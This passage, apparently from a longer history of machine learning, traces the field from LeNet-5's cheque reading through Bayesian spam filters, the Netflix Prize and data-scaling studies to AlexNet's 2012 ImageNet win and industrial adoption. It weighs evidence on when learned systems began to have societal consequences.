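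LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on one processor of a Silicon Graphics server, about as long as the 1989 network had taken. It did nearly 40 times as much work in that time, measured by multiplying connections by training examples. The researchers had used the gain in computer speed to train a bigger network on more data. They estimated that LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training in 1989, and more data than anyone had.

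### Into the banks

Banks paid people to type in the amount on each cheque. To do this automatically, a program has to find the amount among other strings of digits, such as the date, and then separate characters that may touch. The system in LeCun and colleagues' 1998 paper generated many ways of cutting the ink into characters, and LeNet-5 scored every candidate piece. The system used rules about how people write amounts to remove impossible readings, then chose the reading with the best total score. If its confidence was too low, it sent the cheque to a human operator.

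The option to reject a cheque made an imperfect reader worth buying. Banks considered automation economical once a machine could read half of the cheques with less than 1% error, and people could handle the other half. The Bell Laboratories system was one of the first to meet that standard on a realistic mixture of business and personal cheques. On 646 business cheques, it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%, while its predecessor had read 68% correctly at the same error rate. These cheques were machine-printed, so the figures don't measure how well it read handwriting.

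In 1995 independent testers found the neural network system better than other commercial systems at reading cheque amounts. NCR, which sold cheque-reading equipment to banks, built it into its products, and several US banks used it from June 1996. The 1998 paper gives the volume as millions of cheques per day in its abstract, results and conclusions, but as millions per month in its introduction. The daily figure appears more often and is probably the intended one. Both figures come from the developers, who named none of the banks and published no counts, so millions per month is the safer minimum.

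Even the lower figure amounts to routine use, which began in 1996. In the 1989 demonstration, the network read digits from real mail at an error rate its developers considered state of the art. Most of the next seven years went to technical work, because the 1989 system could not have met the banks' standard for whole cheques. The banks started using the improved system about a year after the 1995 test, so institutional slowness explains little of the delay in this case.

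It is harder to argue that the system had reached the stage of societal consequence by 1998. It read many people's cheques, but it gave them the same result as a clerk would have, presumably at lower cost to the bank. There is no measured effect on bank charges or jobs.

### What 1989 lacked

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 postcode network to see how much 33 years of progress could improve it. The original digits seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to 16 by 16 pixels and used as many for training and testing as the original had. His copy misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. He then changed the training methods and the amount of data while keeping the network almost the same size.

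| Training methods | Training digits | Mistakes out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1989 | 7,291 | 82 |
| Modern | 7,291 | 32 |
| Close to 1989 | 50,000 | 54 |
| Modern | 50,000 | 24 |

Modern methods removed about 60% of the mistakes, and seven times as much data removed about a third. These effects aren't fully separate, because the biggest single gain among the modern methods, from 72 mistakes to 43, came with shifting the training images by a pixel at random, which is an easy way to make more data. Karpathy also measured each change on the same test digits, which tends to make the changes he kept look better than they are, and the difference between 32 and 24 mistakes could be chance.

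Faster hardware cut this small network's training time from three days to about 90 seconds on a laptop, a speedup of roughly 3,000 times, but didn't by itself improve its accuracy. One workstation running continuously in 1989 could complete about 120 training runs in a year, while Karpathy's laptop could do as many in about three hours. Researchers who can test an idea in a minute and a half will find good methods sooner, so some of the gain from better methods is indirectly due to hardware. Karpathy also concluded that, beyond a certain point, improving the 1989 system much further would have required a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer.

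### Why success with digits did not spread

Recognising digits was unusually well suited to machine learning. There are only ten digits, each is recognisable in a small image, and the post office and the census supplied thousands of examples. Nobody had a comparable collection for most other tasks. LeCun recalls in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI* that data was expensive because researchers could not yet gather it from the internet.

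Computing power was just as limiting. A 1989 speech recognition network with about 18,000 connections, less than a third as many as the postcode network, took 18 days to train on a small supercomputer. Its developer, Alex Waibel, suggested building larger systems from separately trained parts. Software was also scarce. LeCun recalls, in an interview quoted in Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*, that anyone who wanted to use a neural network had to write backpropagation in Fortran or C. His group had built a program for this, but most groups had nothing like it.

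Meanwhile Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues, also at Bell Laboratories, developed a rival method, the support vector machine. It separates two classes with a boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. These examples, called support vectors, alone determine the boundary. In its simplest form the boundary is a straight line or flat plane, which cannot separate, for example, a cluster of one class from a ring of the other around it. Adding the squared distance from the centre as a new feature solves this, because that distance is small for the cluster and large for the ring.

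For images, the useful new features might be products of pixels, but there are far too many to list. A 20-by-20 image has 80,200 products of two pixels and more than a billion products of four. The support vector machine does not have to calculate them individually, because it only compares pairs of examples, and there is a shortcut for the comparison. For two examples with two features each, (1, 2) and (3, 1), multiplying matching features and adding gives 1×3 + 2×1 = 5, and squaring that gives 25. The long way is to write each example (*a*, *b*) as the three products *a*², √2*ab* and *b*², then multiply matching products and add, which also gives 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. Raising the sum of matching features to the fourth power instead covers all products of four pixels with about as little computation.

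On MNIST, versions of the support vector machine had error rates of 0.8% to 1.4%, compared with 0.8% for LeNet-5 trained with distorted digits and 0.7% for a combination of three smaller networks. LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty in these figures at about 0.1%, so the best results were practically equal. They found the support vector machine's accuracy remarkable because the basic version used no knowledge of images. It would have done equally well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way.

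The support vector machine also had a firmer theory. Training one means solving an optimisation problem with no local minima worse than the best solution, so training cannot get stuck in one, and Vapnik's work connected the choice of boundary to the expected error on new cases. Neural networks lacked a comparable theory. LeCun and colleagues admitted that it was "somewhat of a theoretical mystery" why local minima did so little harm, and they were equally puzzled that networks with so many weights did well on new cases. The support vector machine was a reasonable choice for a researcher with a few thousand examples and an ordinary computer, because it offered about the same accuracy with fewer design decisions and a result that others could reproduce exactly.

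The networks' one practical advantage was speed after training. The most accurate support vector machines needed far more arithmetic to read each digit, although a streamlined version with a 1.1% error rate needed only about 60% more than LeNet-5. LeCun and colleagues predicted that the advantage of neural networks would grow as training databases grew. In 1998 few fields had databases large enough to test this.

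LeCun now calls the years that followed a "black period", when other researchers both ignored and mocked neural networks. He stopped working on them between 1996 and 2002, and spent part of that time on image compression. Because later events proved him right, he may overstate the mockery. Companies kept using neural networks after they fell out of fashion among researchers. His own group reported in 1998 that a large proportion of commercial character recognition systems used a neural network trained with backpropagation.

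## Spam filters, search, recommendations and advertising, 1998 to 2012

By 1998 LeCun had stopped working on neural networks, but other kinds of machine learning were about to become profitable on the web. Companies recorded what millions of people typed, clicked, rated and deleted online, and fairly simple methods could learn from these records. Most users had no reason to know that a program was learning from what they did.

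### One message through a spam filter

In 1998, most spam filters ran on rules that their users wrote. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) argued in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* that few users could write good rules and that junk mail kept changing. They used a method called naive Bayes to train a filter on mail that people had already sorted.

Naive Bayes starts with the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by one ratio for each word. The ratio is the share of spam that contains the word divided by the share of legitimate mail that contains it. Suppose a user has sorted 1,000 messages, 400 of them spam. The starting odds that a new message is spam are 400 to 600, or 0.67. The message contains the words "free", "prize" and "meeting", which appear in spam and legitimate mail with these invented frequencies.

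| Word | Share of spam | Share of legitimate mail | Ratio | Odds after this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 30% | 5% | 6 | 4 |
| prize | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 80 |
| meeting | 1% | 10% | 0.1 | 8 |

The final odds are 8 to 1, which is a probability of 8/9, or 89%. (The 1998 filter also multiplied by a ratio for each listed word that the message lacked.)

The method is naive because it assumes that, within spam and within legitimate mail, one word's presence doesn't change the chance of another, whereas real words often depend on each other. If every message with "prize" also contained "free", then "free" would add no evidence, and the correct odds would be 0.67 × 20 × 0.1 = 1.33, a probability of 57%. Naive Bayes is often overconfident for this reason. It can still filter spam with rather poor probabilities, as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

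Sahami and colleagues set the threshold for blocking a message at a 99.9% probability of spam, because losing a real message is much worse than seeing a spam. If *p* is that probability, blocking makes sense when *p* times the harm of seeing a spam exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of losing a real message. A threshold of 99.9% therefore treats a lost message as 999 times as bad as a spam. The example message, at 89%, would stay in the inbox. If it contained "click", with a ratio of 20, instead of "meeting", the odds of spam would be 1,600 to 1 and the filter would block it.

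On 251 test messages, a filter that used only words caught 94.3% of the junk, and 97.1% of what it blocked was junk. The researchers then added about 35 phrases and 20 other features, such as whether a message came from a university address or arrived at night. They had come up with most of these other features in one short meeting. The improved filter caught 98.3% of the junk and blocked no legitimate messages.

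In a more realistic test, they trained the filter on one person's mail from the previous year and tested it on all 222 messages that arrived the following week. The filter caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and blocked three of the 177 legitimate ones. Two of the three were news stories of little interest to the user, and the third was a spam message that somebody had forwarded. The researchers concluded that the technology was ready for commercial use, though one week of one person's mail is weak evidence for that.

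*A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) describes how the programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing filtering rules by hand, then got much better results from a Bayesian filter. Blocking every message that contained "click" caught 79.7% of Graham's spam, but also 1.2% of his real mail, and stricter rules blocked more real mail. The Bayesian filter, trained on about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 real ones, missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no real mail. It scored each message using the fifteen words in it that gave the strongest evidence for or against spam. One of the best indicators of spam was "ff0000", the web code for bright red, which Graham had not thought to look for.

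Another filter from 1998 had caught only 92% of spam while blocking 1.16% of real mail. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham attributed people's failure to adopt the idea over the next four years to such results. The two filters were tested on different people's mail, and Graham's was easier to tell from spam because it had an unusual vocabulary, full of the names of programming languages. Still, a filter that blocks more than one real message in a hundred is hard to recommend, so poor performance probably slowed adoption more than reluctance to try something new did.

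Mozilla, the free software project behind a popular browser and mail program, then built basic junk-mail classification into its software. *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reported that by August 2003 spammers were designing messages to get past Bayesian filters. This is good evidence that the filters were widely used, since spammers had no reason to adapt until the filters reduced the number of replies they got. Routine use of learned spam filters therefore dates from about 2003, five years after the demonstration.

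### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, announced a public contest with a $1 million prize for the first team to predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than Cinematch, the learned recommendation system it already used. Contestants received about 100 million ratings, each from one to five stars. According to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, these came from 480,189 customers and covered 17,770 films. Only about 1.2% of possible customer-film pairs had a rating.

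Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error of the predictions. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) reports that predicting each film's average rating for every user scored 1.054 on one hidden set of ratings, while Cinematch scored 0.951. The target on that set was 0.856, so a team had to improve on Cinematch by about as much as Cinematch had improved on simple averages. Netflix published the teams' scores on this set during the contest, but decided the winner on a second set whose scores it kept secret, so that nobody could win by tuning a system to the public scores.

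The most successful single method was matrix factorization, which gives each customer and each film a short list of numbers. It predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products to a baseline. If the baseline is 3.6 stars, the customer's numbers are (1.0, −0.5) and the film's are (0.8, 0.4), the predicted rating is 3.6 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 4.2 stars.

If the customer gave the film 5 stars, the error is 0.8. Training changes each number by the step size times the error times the number it was multiplied by. With a step size of 0.1, the customer's numbers become (1.064, −0.468), the film's become (0.88, 0.36), and the prediction rises to 4.37. After this is repeated over 100 million ratings, films that the same people like have similar numbers, without anyone having to label a film as a comedy. The family-tree network of 1986 had learned six numbers for each person in much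 the same way. This step-by-step training made the method practical for such a large dataset. A contestant calling himself Simon Funk described it on a blog.

After a year, a team called Korbell won a progress prize with an improvement of 8.43%. Xavier Amatriain of Netflix says in *Big & Personal* (2013) that the team worked more than 2,000 hours and combined 107 algorithms. Netflix looked at the best two. Matrix factorization scored 0.8914 by itself, and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a kind of neural network, scored 0.8990. A simple blend of both scored 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch, so the other 105 algorithms added only about one percentage point.

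Netflix began using those two models after its engineers made them work with more than 5 billion ratings and with the new ratings members kept adding. A neural network was therefore recommending films to the public while most machine learning researchers were ignoring neural networks.

The remaining improvement took two more years. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* reports that the winning team, BellKor, submitted its entry 20 minutes before the only other team to reach 10%. The winning system blended hundreds of models. Progress may have slowed partly because customers rate inconsistently, which limits how accurately anyone can predict their ratings. Amatriain thinks the target was fairly close to that limit.

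Netflix never used the full winning system. It tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. Its business was also moving to streaming, where it could record what members watched. The contest was still a bargain for Netflix, whose chief executive, Reed Hastings, compared it to hiring people with doctorates for a dollar an hour.

### Ranking advertisements and films

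Netflix wanted to know what to show each member, and ratings were only an indirect measure of that. Search companies had the same problem with advertisements. Overture, an early seller of search advertising, ranked advertisers by how much they bid for each click. Google also considered how often people clicked. Suppose one advertiser bids $2.00 and 1% of viewers click, while another bids $0.50 and 6% click. A thousand displays bring in $20 from the first and $30 from the second, so the lower bidder should come first.

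Google could measure the click rate of an established advertisement directly, but it had to predict the rate for a new one from how people responded to similar advertisements, which is a machine learning problem. Better predictions were worth a great deal of money because advertising brought in nearly all of Google's revenue. Google's ordinary search results are a less clear example of machine learning. Its early advantage in search came largely from using the links between pages and the words in those links. PageRank, its formula for scoring pages by their links, was not fitted to examples of good search results.

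Netflix has described its ranking in more detail. The simplest version gives each title a score of *w*₁ × popularity + *w*₂ × predicted rating + *b*, and learns the weights from records of what members did and did not play. Later versions used many more features. In *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) reported more than 65 million members and 100 million hours of viewing a day. Recommendations influenced about 80% of those hours, and the rest came from searches. Over the years, personalisation had cut the share of members who cancelled each month by several percentage points. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimated that this was saving the company more than $1 billion a year.

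Both figures come from two Netflix employees, and the saving is an estimate with little published working. The 80% doesn't show how much viewing the recommendations added, because most members would have watched something anyway. But Netflix chose its improvements by giving different versions to different groups of members and comparing how many stayed subscribed, which is a better method than most companies have for testing whether a new tool helps.

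### More data or a better algorithm

In the 1970s a group at IBM tried to recognise speech by fitting a model of which words tend to follow which, without encoding any grammar. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the group's largest source of text was 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe needed all night for each sentence. The approach was sound, but computers did not become cheap enough to make it useful until long afterwards.

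In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) measured how much the amount of text mattered. They worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker, which had to choose the right word from an easily confused set, such as "then" and "than". Before spending money on new algorithms, they tried giving existing ones much more data.

Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so they could collect a billion words of training data without paying anyone to label it, about a thousand times as much as anyone had used for the task. They trained four methods, including naive Bayes and the perceptron, on increasing amounts of this data and tested them on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. On average over ten sets of words, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the data grew tenfold, and it was still rising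 at a billion words.

| Pair | Accuracy with 1 million words | Accuracy with 1 billion words |
|---|---|---|
| then / than | 96.2% | 98.8% |
| among / between | 81.8% | 90.2% |

The extra data removed about two thirds of the mistakes on the first pair and nearly half on the second. A straight line of this kind also means that each gain requires ten times as much data as the one before, which is affordable only when data is nearly free. Going from 1 million words to 10 million takes 9 million new words, while going from 100 million to a billion takes 900 million for about the same improvement.

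To avoid the cost of labels, Banko and Brill had ten classifiers label new text and kept only the cases where all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose to 97.2% with 100 million words but fell to 95.9% with 500 million, so more data helped reliably only when its labels were correct.

They also found that combining several methods helped with small amounts of data, did little beyond a million words, and hurt accuracy with the largest datasets. Combining methods did help Netflix contestants, because every team had the same ratings and could compete only by improving or combining algorithms. A benchmark with a fixed dataset rewards clever methods even where collecting more data would help more.

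In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They doubted that language would ever be described by laws as short and elegant as those of physics, since even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. Google, where all three worked, had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text, compared with the million words in a standard collection of earlier decades. They thought speech recognition and translation had succeeded because people already produce transcripts and translations for their own purposes, so there are many examples of these tasks.

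Mitchell remembers a growing belief in that decade that algorithms were good enough and that a lack of data and computation was limiting accuracy. That belief goes too far if it means that only quantity matters. Twenty features from a short meeting improved the 1998 spam filter, and the click rates Google used were a new kind of data, not just more of the old kind. Amatriain warns that a useful new feature can look worthless if the model is too simple to use it, as can a powerful model that lacks the right features.

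### Why these tasks came first

Spam filtering, recommendation and advertising suited the methods of the time because people labelled the data simply by using the services. Every click on an advertisement was a labelled example. Graham proposed giving mail programs two delete buttons, one of them for spam, so that users would train their filters as they deleted mail. By 2013 Netflix was receiving millions of ratings a day and also recorded which recommendations members had ignored.

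Most mistakes also did little harm. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say that a typical Netflix member looks at 10 to 20 titles and loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds, so one bad suggestion matters little if there is a good one beside it. A recommender can therefore be valuable even if most of its suggestions are wrong, while a bank could not have used a cheque reader that was wrong most of the time. The exception was when a spam filter blocked real mail, but engineers could make that rare by raising the filter's threshold and letting more spam through.

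A company could introduce a new ranking formula without scanners, vehicles or hospital staff. It changed the software on its own computers, and every user had the new version at once. It knew within hours whether people were clicking more, but it took months to learn whether they kept using the service. Clicks were an imperfect measure, since people may click on things they later regret. The old methods worked well enough that newer ones added little at first. Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues write in *Deep learning for recommender systems* that neural networks with many layers took a while to make a difference to recommendation, even after they had transformed other areas.

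### Did societal consequence begin here?

Mitchell says that "things really broke open" in 2012. On this view, the earlier systems improved products without changing much in people's lives. Email, search and online video would have spread anyway, and a slightly better choice of film is a small benefit. None of the figures from Netflix or the spam filters measures a change in wages, health, prices or political opinions. Targeted advertising moved money between companies, but we can't tell from that how much it changed what people bought.

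The case for an earlier date depends on how many people were affected and what they saw. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt compared personalised ranking with ranking by popularity, using an index that equals 1 if everyone watches the same title and the size of the catalogue if all titles are watched equally. At a typical position in the ranking, the index was about four times as high with personalisation. They acknowledge that random suggestions would also spread viewing out, but members were more likely to play the personalised ones. So learned ranking changed what people watched, compared with what a simpler program would have offered. The measurement dates from 2015, but most of the ranking methods predated the neural networks that came after 2012.

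Spam filters affected even more people, though less visibly. If deleting a spam takes one second, as Graham assumed, every million spams that reach inboxes take people about 278 hours to delete.

The earlier date is more convincing if changing the information that much of the public sees counts as a societal consequence. Learned systems were doing that by the late 2000s, several years earlier than in the common account. These systems provide little evidence either way about larger effects, such as changes in people's work or health. Statisticians' credit scorecards, already widespread before 1980, are a stronger example of an early effect on people's lives.

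## The ImageNet result of 2012

In 1998, LeCun and colleagues predicted that neural networks would gain an advantage over rival methods as training databases grew. Testing this on photographs required a far larger labelled collection than anyone had at the time, and the web made it possible to build one.

### Fourteen million photographs and five guesses

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, first released in 2009 and intended to cover most English nouns. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the collection's builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and looked up each one on several image search engines. To find more pictures, they repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

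Search engines return many wrong pictures, so the builders paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Several people voted on each picture, and difficult categories such as "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat". By 2014 ImageNet had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. When the contest organisers rechecked 1,500 of its test images, they found five wrong labels.

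The annual contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training images. An older contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 images that year. Teams ran their programs on test images (100,000 in 2012) and sent in their answers. From 2011 on, only the organisers had the correct labels.

Each image had one label, even if it showed several things. A program that answered "apple" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple would be marked wrong if the label was "strawberry", so the organisers allowed five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of test images where none of the five guesses matches the label, while the top-1 error counts only the program's first choice. Five random guesses would give a top-5 error of 99.5%, and one team had that score in 2014.

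### AlexNet

The winners in 2010 and 2011 used features that people had designed, such as summaries of the edges in small patches of the image. They used learning mainly in the last step, where a support vector machine or similar classifier sorted the images by these features. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described a network that learned its own features from the colour values of the pixels. They entered it as SuperVision, but it became known as AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky.

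AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three in which every unit was connected to every unit of the layer before. It had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once. The network went through the 1.2 million training images about 90 times in five to six days.

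The winning top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on all 15 million images then in ImageNet. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave an error of 16.4%, and a single such network gave 18.2%. The Tokyo team had also averaged several classifiers, so a single AlexNet beat a combination of older methods by eight percentage points. The test set had 100,000 images, so a gap this large can't be due to luck.

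### What each ingredient contributed

Most of AlexNet's ingredients were old, but its units were fairly new. Networks of the 1980s used S-shaped units such as σ(*x*), whose slope is 0.25 when the unit's total input *x* is 0 but 0.007 when it is 5. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope, so a unit with a large total input passes back almost none of the signal, and the weights leading into it hardly change. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output the larger of 0 and *x* and have a slope of 1 for every positive *x*.

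A network with 60 million weights is especially likely to memorise its training images. One of the two main ways Krizhevsky and colleagues countered this was to train on random squares of 224 by 224 pixels cut from images of 256 by 256, and on their mirror images. By their count, this made 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each picture. They also varied the colours slightly.

The other remedy, dropout, switches off each unit in two of the layers with probability one half every time the network processes a training image, so no unit can rely on particular others being present. During testing, all units are on and their outputs are halved. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

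GPUs made all this practical. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (Dean, 2022) traces their use for neural networks to 2004, when two researchers ran a network nearly twenty times faster on a GPU. In a 2026 interview with Mitchell, Hinton recalls telling about a thousand people at a 2009 conference that GPUs made such programs about thirty times faster. Without a thirtyfold speedup, AlexNet would have taken five or six months to train instead of five or six days.

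The table gives an approximate date for each ingredient and what Krizhevsky and colleagues measured when they changed it.

| Ingredient | Date | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1980; trained by backpropagation in 1989 | Removing a middle layer raised top-1 error by about 2 points |
| Backpropagation | Widely known from 1986 | Not tested, since all the training depended on it |
| Altered copies of images | In use by 1998 | Colour changes cut top-1 error by over 1 point; no figure for the random squares |
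| GPUs | 2004 | A larger network on two GPUs had 1.2 points less top-5 error than a smaller one on a single GPU |
| Large labelled dataset | 2009 | A network with one extra layer, trained first on all of ImageNet, had a top-5 error of 16.6%, against 18.2% for the standard network without that training |
| Rectified linear units | 2010 | A small test network learned six times faster |
| Dropout | 2012 | No figure in the paper; Hinton remembers about 1 point |

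Adjusting the outputs of neighbouring units cut top-5 error by 1.2 points, and summarising overlapping regions of the image cut it by 0.3. Averaging the network's answers over ten crops of each test image cut it by another 1.3. If these gains and the one from the second GPU simply add up, they total 4 points. AlexNet's error on the 2010 test images was 17.0%, so without them it would have been about 21%, still below the 25.7% of the best published result with older methods.

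A large network, a lot of labelled data and enough computation to train the network on that data probably explain most of the victory, since these refinements don't. We can't tell from the experiments how much each of the three contributed, because Krizhevsky and colleagues never reported training the same network on a small part of ImageNet. In a later epilogue to the paper, they called the dataset "the essential missing ingredient".

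As an undergraduate in 1990, Dean tried to train neural networks on many processors at once and hoped that 64 would be enough for interesting problems. Dean estimates that the field needed about a million times the computing power of 1990, and that it had this much from about 2008.

### Two GPUs in a bedroom

Hinton says LeCun saw that a neural network could win the contest, but the students and postdocs in LeCun's laboratory all declined to work on it. In Toronto, the idea came from Ilya Sutskever, another of Hinton's students. Hinton didn't really want to work on it either. Sutskever wanted Krizhevsky to do it because Krizhevsky had already trained networks on small images. Hinton bought two GPUs, which Krizhevsky ran in his bedroom. Hinton credits the result to Sutskever's conviction and Krizhevsky's exceptionally fast code, and says his own contributions included the rectified units,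 the random squares and dropout.

Computer vision researchers had been hard to persuade. Hinton recalls that when networks learned to read digits, these researchers replied that this was not real vision. Around the time of AlexNet, the field's leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The objection had some merit for people who wanted to understand vision, but it didn't show that the networks would work badly.

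Hinton says that two of the most vigorous opponents of neural networks, Jitendra Malik and Andrew Zisserman, conceded after seeing the 2012 results that they had been wrong. Zisserman then switched to neural networks, and within about a year his group was building better ones than Hinton's. This is the winner's account, but the contest results support it. Zisserman's group at Oxford had an error of 27.0% in 2012 with hand-designed features. With neural networks, its error fell to 15.2% in 2013 and 7.3% in 2014, when the group came second. Malik's group also used a neural network when it entered the 2014 contest for locating objects.

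The rest of the field switched to deep convolutional networks almost as fast. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used them, as did nearly all of those in 2014. But the 2013 winner in the task of locating every object in a picture still relied mainly on hand-designed features and used a neural network only to rescore the results.

A benchmark made this speed possible. The teams that lost to AlexNet had used the same training images and the same test, so they could hardly attribute their loss to differences in the data. They could also copy the winner cheaply, since Krizhevsky and colleagues had put their GPU code online and the hardware was sold to consumers for video games.

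### Was it a discontinuity?

A discontinuity here means a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The table gives the winning top-5 error for each year. The figures up to 2014, from Russakovsky and colleagues, cover entries that used only the contest's training data. The 2015 figure is from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winning error | Share of the previous year's error removed |
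|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 46% |

Between 2010 and 2011 the error fell by 2.4 points. The next year it fell by 9.4 points, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the same figure. But cutting the error from 2% to 1% is probably harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%, so AI Impacts prefers measures that give more weight to improvements at low error rates. On those measures, AlexNet was four or six years ahead of the trend, short of the ten years AI Impacts uses to mark a large discontinuity.

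These estimates depend on a trend drawn through two points. If the older methods had stopped improving, AlexNet was worth far more than six years, because they might never have caught up. Hinton remembers them levelling off at an error of about 25%, and the runner-up in 2012 did slightly worse than the winner of 2011. However, the organisers had replaced 90 of the categories with breeds of dog, which are hard to tell apart. The Xerox group that won in 2011 with 25.8% scored 27.1% in 2012, so the test had probably become harder. The 2010 test images stayed the same, so they give a cleaner comparison. The best error on them fell from 28.2% to 25.7% in 2011 and then to AlexNet's 17.0%, again roughly three years' progress ahead of trend.

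The years after 2012 are at least as informative. The winners of 2014 and 2015 each removed a larger share of the remaining error than AlexNet had, whereas progress should have returned to its earlier pace after a single lucky jump. The rate of progress therefore changed in 2012, as well as the level. Part of the reason is that more people were trying. The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined.

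### Speech recognition got there first

Hinton says deep networks had already proved effective in speech recognition in 2009. A speech recogniser cuts sound into short slices, and its acoustic model estimates how well each slice fits thousands of possible fragments of speech. The standard acoustic model described these fragments with mixtures of bell curves. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain that researchers had tried neural networks for this task two decades earlier. Those networks had only one layer of hidden units and did not improve on the standard method enough to replace it.

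Researchers trained the new networks' many layers one at a time to capture patterns in the sound without labels, then used backpropagation to adjust the whole network. After success on a small benchmark, three research groups tried such networks on five tasks with large vocabularies. They did well against highly tuned standard systems on all five, and on some they beat the best earlier results by a large margin. The article had authors from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, so the main industrial laboratories had changed their minds before most people had heard of AlexNet.

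Hinton says the 2009 speech system was only "a bit better" than the best existing technology and made no great impression outside the field. DARPA's evaluations had given speech researchers millions of examples, but vision researchers had no comparable dataset until ImageNet. Speech changed before vision, which fits the explanation that a lack of labelled data was holding neural networks back.

The work on speech recognition also shows that researchers didn't yet know which of their ideas mattered. The speech groups presented training without labels as central to their method. Krizhevsky and colleagues skipped it and still won, though they expected it to help.

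This history is the main argument that the 2012 result made long-running earlier work visible. Convolution and backpropagation had been available for decades. By 2012, neural networks had also cut the error rate on handwritten digits from 0.7% in 1998 to below 0.3%. None of this progress could show in the contest results while the leading entrants used hand-designed features. If LeCun's students had entered a network in 2010 or 2011, the table might show two moderate improvements instead of one large one. *Academic competitions* (2023) likewise describes the contest as a catalyst and test bed for deep learning, not the origin of its methods.

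Despite this preparation, the result wasn't predictable. Even people who knew the ingredients well, including Hinton, were reluctant to spend time on the contest, and most vision researchers expected the approach to fail. Rectified units and dropout were also recent, so a network entered in 2010 would probably have done worse than AlexNet. The measured improvement equaled about three to six years of progress. Vision researchers' beliefs changed more abruptly, because many of them had ignored the evidence from digit and speech recognition.

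### Into companies, 2012 to 2016

Companies soon began competing for the people who could build these networks. Hinton and his students set up a small company solely to sell it, and in 2012 they auctioned it from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe. Microsoft, Google, Baidu and DeepMind, then a young AI company, bid in increments of at least $1 million. Hinton's team stopped the auction at $44 million because they preferred to work at Google, where Hinton had spent the summer with Dean.

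Google was already training large networks with its DistBelief software, which spread the training of one network over many computers. Researchers used it to build a network about a hundred times larger than earlier ones. After this network was trained on unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, some of its units responded to human faces or cats. Adobe, IBM and Microsoft entered teams in the 2013 ImageNet contest, which a company called Clarifai won. Google's entry won the main contest in 2014.

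Speech recognition reached the public first. Hinton says Android phones began using the new acoustic models in 2012, which brought them level with Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Routine use therefore came about three years after the 2009 demonstration, compared with seven years for the cheque reader. The phone companies already had recordings, users and a working recogniser, so they had to replace just one component.

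The date for images is less exact. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in the 2017 reprint of their paper that Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and many other companies had widely deployed deep networks for vision, so routine use came within five years of the contest. Dean adds that Google designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit, to run trained networks. It was ten to a hundred times better than other processors of the time in speed and work per watt, and Google used it for speech recognition, translation and image classification. A company is unlikely to design a chip for a technology it is only trying out. But both accounts come from people who worked at Google, and neither measures how much the products changed people's lives.

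Free software toolkits that automate backpropagation spread the methods beyond the large companies. Theano appeared in 2010, Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and PyTorch followed in 2016. By 2022 people had downloaded TensorFlow more than fifty million times.

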